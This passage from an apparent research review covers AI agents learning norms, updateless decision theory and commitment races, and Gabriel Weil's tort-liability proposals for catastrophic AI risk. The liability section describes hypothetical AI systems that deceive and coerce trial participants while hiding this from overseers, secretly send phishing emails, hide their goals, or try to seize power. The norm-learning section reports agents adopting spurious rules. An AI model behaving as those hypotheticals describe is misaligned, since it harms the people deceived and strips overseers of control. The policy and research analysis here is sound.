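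In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. By the end it had accepted, on average, 83% of the five norms. However, only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, so it had learned eight or nine spurious norms for every four real ones. Some of these overlapped with real norms, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% dirt when the real threshold was 30%. Others came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone walk about while it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that walking about then was forbidden.

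The learner also missed a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. It gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. An agent like this in human society would follow many imaginary rules and might ignore some important ones that people find hard to keep.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. The comparison somewhat favors their method, since their learner had a reasonably accurate model of its world and a list of candidate norms that included the right ones.

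The second experiment compared groups that practised all five norms with groups that practised none. The agents' total reward kept rising in the groups with norms, and few of their apple fields dried up, while the fields of the other groups dried up quickly. The duty to clean the river accounted for much of the benefit. The rules against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the agents got no reward from the apples they left uneaten.

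In the third project, six agents lived for a limited time. When one died, a newcomer who knew none of the norms replaced it. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive when lives lasted 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer often had only one other agent to learn it from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, at random, with probabilities based on their beliefs, so they tended to abandon long tasks halfway.

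The last experiment began with three agents and no established norms. The agents tried out possible norms, watched one another do so, and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Useless norms could persist because the agents had a built-in dislike of breaking any norm they believed in. No agent punished another in any of the experiments, so the results concern how agents learn norms and don't explain why an agent without that dislike would obey them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that designers can often build machines that want to comply.

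### When should an agent disregard what it has learned?

Soto worked with Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on "updateless" agents, which stick to the policy that their earlier beliefs favoured. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. On heads, someone asks the agent for $100. On tails, that person pays the agent $1,000, but only after working out that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

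½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450.

Once the coin has landed on heads, paying means losing $100. An agent that updates on the coin will refuse, and since the other person can predict this, it gets nothing on tails either. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying. An updateless agent pays without needing to commit, because it still follows the plan that was best according to its prior.

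The same bet works if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Suppose the agent is asked to pay if the trillionth digit is even and collects if it is odd. Before doing the calculation, the agent thinks each is equally likely, so paying is again worth $450 on average. Once it knows that the digit is even, it has the same reason to refuse as before. So it would do better if its choice didn't depend on the calculation. But an agent can't ignore every calculation, because it needs mathematics to act sensibly in other situations.

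To study this, researchers need probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has settled. A logical inductor is a program that supplies them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its prices become more reliable the longer it runs. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed running an inductor briefly to choose a policy for using the knowledge of an inductor that ran for longer. It is hard to decide when to stop the first run. If it is too short, the agent may choose a terrible policy because its beliefs are poor, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the digit and won't pay.

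Soto wrote the fellowship report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* and lists Demski and Alex Appel as co-authors. Its algorithm also used logical inductors, but made mathematical learning part of the decision procedure, with many competing participants jointly improving the structure the agent used to decide. One aim was an agent that would never gain from binding itself in advance. Nora and Dusan record that the algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, which they don't name. They also record that the project worked out which properties conflict. The framework didn't determine what the agent should update on, so the designer still had to choose.

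Soto came to think that this conflict between learning and commitment is fundamental. An agent wouldn't avoid the conflict by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would just be updateless.

The conflict matters most when agents bargain. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, will avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can win by driving straight. Each driver may therefore want to commit to driving straight early, before learning anything that would make swerving look wise. If both do this, they crash. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would easily avoid such "commitment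 races".

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so new information can't make it inconsistent with its earlier plans. The exception would be if another agent set out to punish it for learning something, but the punisher should normally lose by doing this.

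Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted caricaturing them as scared of information. But Soto objected that such an agent must decide in advance which of its future actions will depend on which facts, using only its prior. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because an agent's opponents become more intelligent too, just as a better Go player finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself.

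Yudkowsky is right about the definition, and Soto accepts this, but Soto's reply still seems to hold. A plan can be best according to an agent's prior and still lead to a crash if that prior is wrong about the other driver. It is much less clear how often this would happen, because that depends on what advanced agents would believe before they started bargaining. Soto grants that most of their thinking might turn out to be safe in practice.

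One reader suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would still pay in the coin version of the bet, give up the winnings in the pi version, and never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates calculation from observation, and thought that other agents might not accept the same restraint. The compromise looks attractive if bets on mathematics are rare, but Soto expected bargaining to produce equivalent situations.

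Demski has continued to work towards an agent that has no reason to change how it makes decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

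## How would the law project make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk?

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed changing American law so that people hurt in a limited AI accident could also collect money for the much larger disaster the developer had risked. Weil was the only lawyer among the 2023 fellows and, with Sammy Martin, one of the few who worked on governance. He had a background in climate policy. In the 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, on AXRP, he said he had known about AI risk for over a decade without seeing what role he could play. His mentor, Alan Chan of the Montreal institute Mila, helped him with the technical side.

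Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as car accidents and medical malpractice. A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are money to make up for the harm. The prospect of paying damages also gives people a reason to be careful. That incentive matters for AI because a developer collects the profits from a new system while strangers bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality.

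### What ordinary liability leaves out

In most accident cases, the plaintiff must prove **negligence**, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that such care would have prevented the injury. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them similarly to ask only whether an AI developer skipped some established safety practice. But nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice, cause serious harm and owe nothing.

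Under **strict liability**, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that remain very risky even when people are careful. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. In product liability, which also has a reputation for being strict, a plaintiff who complains of a bad design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, so the same difficulty arises.

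Strict liability still gives a developer far too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, even if courts always make it pay what it can. Weil understood in 2024 that liability insurance topped out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so that would cover about 1,000 deaths. A company that did $1 trillion of damage would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, making it ten times bigger costs the company nothing more.

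### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil would start by having courts or legislatures treat the training and deployment of unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems as abnormally dangerous. This would cover accidents where the company can afford to pay for the damage. For larger accidents, he would use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. He justifies them on the grounds that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, whereas many people think of them as a punishment for outrageous behaviour.

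Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The participants fall ill and sue. The company that deployed the system presumably thought it was trustworthy, or it wouldn't have deployed it, and could not have been sure that the harm from a failure would be this limited. Weil would make the company pay for the worse failures it had risked.

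Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that risk is

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a smaller, related accident. If the court in that case would award $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment is

10% × $10 billion = $1 billion.

The developer now faces a cost equal to the risk it imposes on everyone else. If it expected to make only $500 million from the system, it would do better to wait until it could make the system safer.

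Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If the small accident would do $50 million of harm, CP is $50 million and CT is 10% of that, or $5 million. CP/CT is then 10, and the award is $10 billion if the last fraction equals 1.

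Weil isn't consistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that a court could use the harm the system actually did. In that case CP/CT would be 1, the award would be $1 billion, and the developer's expected payment would be only $100 million, a tenth of the risk. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) has the same problem. In its example, 100 trial participants share $2 billion because the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but that sum covers the risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Courts would have to use expected harm for the incentive to work as Weil intends.

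The last fraction measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of disaster, the elasticity EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. A plaintiff with an elasticity of 1 would get five times the punitive damages of an equally injured plaintiff with an elasticity of 0.2.

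Without this adjustment, the clinical trial company might just stop its system from recruiting patients. That would prevent the lawsuit without reducing the system's tendency to deceive people. Weil wants the largest awards in cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the accident is to fix the underlying fault.

He would also require developers to carry liability insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. Before training a system, they would need cover for the capabilities they expected it to have, and before deploying it, for those they had measured. A developer who thought the risk was negligible would still have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. If insurers were willing to cover $100 billion, compensatory damages could deal with harms up to that size, and punitive damages would be needed only for the risk of larger ones.

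These proposals would require changes to American law. Weil considers strict liability a modest step that courts could take themselves, though he doesn't expect them to do so by default. Changing the rules on punitive damages would be much harder. They currently require malice or recklessness, courts are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation (the trial participants would get 200 times their compensation), and there is no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen. An insurance requirement would need legislation. Another obstacle is that almost every state excludes the value of the victim's life to the victim from damages for a death. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero.

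### Would it work?

The scheme depends on developers expecting smaller accidents, often called warning shots, before a catastrophe. In the invented example, if the smaller accident had a 1% chance instead of 10%, the award would have to be $100 billion, and the company probably couldn't pay that either. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his approach would not work for disasters unlikely to give any warning.

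He replies that the accidents don't have to be numerous, or even happen, as long as developers think one is likely enough to be worth preventing. He also sees no strong reason to think warning shots will be rare, because a system might pursue narrow goals without trying to avoid getting caught, or try to seize power and fail. This is reasonable for clumsy systems but less reassuring for a system that can hide its goals until it can act on them, which is among the cases that worry alignment researchers most. Insurance would help only partly, because premiums would reflect the damage from a disaster only up to the policy's limit.

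Courts would also have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about widely. Weil suggests testing models for particular routes to disaster, estimating how likely the system is to be able to take each one and how likely it is to do so, and adding up the expected harm. The total would be a minimum, because the tests would miss some routes. A jury would then hear experts from both sides and decide what a reasonable developer should have estimated at the time. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs, which Weil thought was arbitrary and harder to apply than it looked.

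Weil's main reply is that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He adds that juries' mistakes are acceptable as long as they don't consistently lean in one direction. He is right that every policy relies on an estimate, but a regulator can require a safety test without deciding whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million. Under Weil's formula, that difference would change the award a thousandfold, and developers may find it hard to plan for such an uncertain penalty.

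Developers might also fix only the visible harms. Weil acknowledged this in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, and said it was why the elasticity should count heavily. The formula offers some protection, because if the developer halves the chance of the small accident without reducing the risk of disaster, the award doubles and the expected payment is still $1 billion. But if the developer eliminates the small accident, it never pays punitive damages. The protection also depends on a court being able to tell a deep fix from a superficial one, which is hard even for AI researchers.

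The most developed alternative is to rely mainly on regulation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued that tort law should fill gaps until regulators act, and support regulation afterwards. They pointed out that lawsuits can take years and that a company's assets limit what it can pay. They also feared that the developers who most underestimated the dangers would be the most eager to deploy, and that strict liability might discourage work whose benefits to society outweighed its risks.

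Weil answered that legislation could set the liability rules in advance, that insurers would restrain overconfident developers, and that governments could subsidize socially useful work. His strongest argument is that the known precautions, which regulators can require, aren't enough, and a developer that must pay for the risk has a reason to look for better ones. He still sees a place for regulation, because liability does little to influence governments, is hard to enforce against foreign companies, and can't deal with election interference or with one company pushing another into a reckless race.

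Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of tort liability, calling it "actively perverse" in some respects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and stressing that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. The 2024 article had already warned that under negligence law a company may avoid investigating its models, in case the results help someone sue. Strict liability removes much of this problem because the plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness. Weil's punitive damages could bring some of it back, because the award depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A company that looked for dangers and found them might face a larger award than one that never looked, unless courts applied the "should have known" test strictly.

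Legal scholars also disagree about insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have, and that the extra cost could outweigh the gain in safety for the people it is meant to protect. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated, and compare it to cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That comparison is encouraging for ordinary AI accidents, but a single disaster of the kind Weil has in mind could cost about 60 times that $16.6 billion.

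### What legislators took up

Weil's influence on legislation is clearest in Rhode Island. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he says he helped design Senate Bill 358. He also supported its House companion, H 5224, in written testimony dated 11 February 2025 (*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*). He told the House Judiciary Committee that existing law would often leave people without compensation when an AI system harmed them and its user had done nothing wrong.

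Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to start a profitable internet business. The system secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The user couldn't have known, and the victims may not be able to identify any precaution the developer should have taken.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made AI developers liable for certain injuries however careful they had been. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and only to injuries to people who weren't using the system. The developer was liable only if the system's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. A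 developer could avoid liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

This is narrower than the strict liability rule for dynamite, and somewhat like an employer's responsibility for an employee. The bill left out the insurance requirement and the punitive damages for near misses, which are the parts of Weil's proposal that deal with uninsurable disasters. The committee recommended holding the bill for further study on the day of Weil's testimony, and FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) records no later action.

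Representative Lauren Carson, who had introduced H 5224, reused most of that bill's wording in H 8052, which she introduced in February 2026. The new bill (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026) dropped the size threshold and the restriction to non-users, but it also strengthened the defences. If a developer's system had met the human standard of care, the developer would also have been protected from claims under existing law, so the bill would have reduced liability in some cases. It again left out insurance and punitive damages.

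The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), whose members include 6,280 businesses, opposed the bill. On 26 March, the committee recommended further study (BillTrack50, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) listed the bill among the session's failures.

New York has a similar bill, A8833, which would make developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to non-users. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) is a referral to committee in January 2026. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the act as creating a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers under product liability. Weil thinks product liability works much like negligence in practice.

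In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a bolder model law for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as Weil proposes, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Any frontier developer that contributed to the AI model could have to pay the full amount. Weil has estimated that sharing liability this way raises the largest payable sum less than tenfold. The act does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages for near misses, so it could deter a $2 billion disaster but would do much less to deter a $1 trillion one.

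Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing Illinois bill SB 3444, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. This would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the harms that Weil thinks the law already deters too little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's review of AI legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

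Weil is now an associate professor of law at Touro University and a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Gabriel Weil*. He regularly advises legislators and sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). In January 2025 he also joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, according to the center's *Gabriel Weil*. His proposal has changed little. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave in February lists strict liability, insurance that scales with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.
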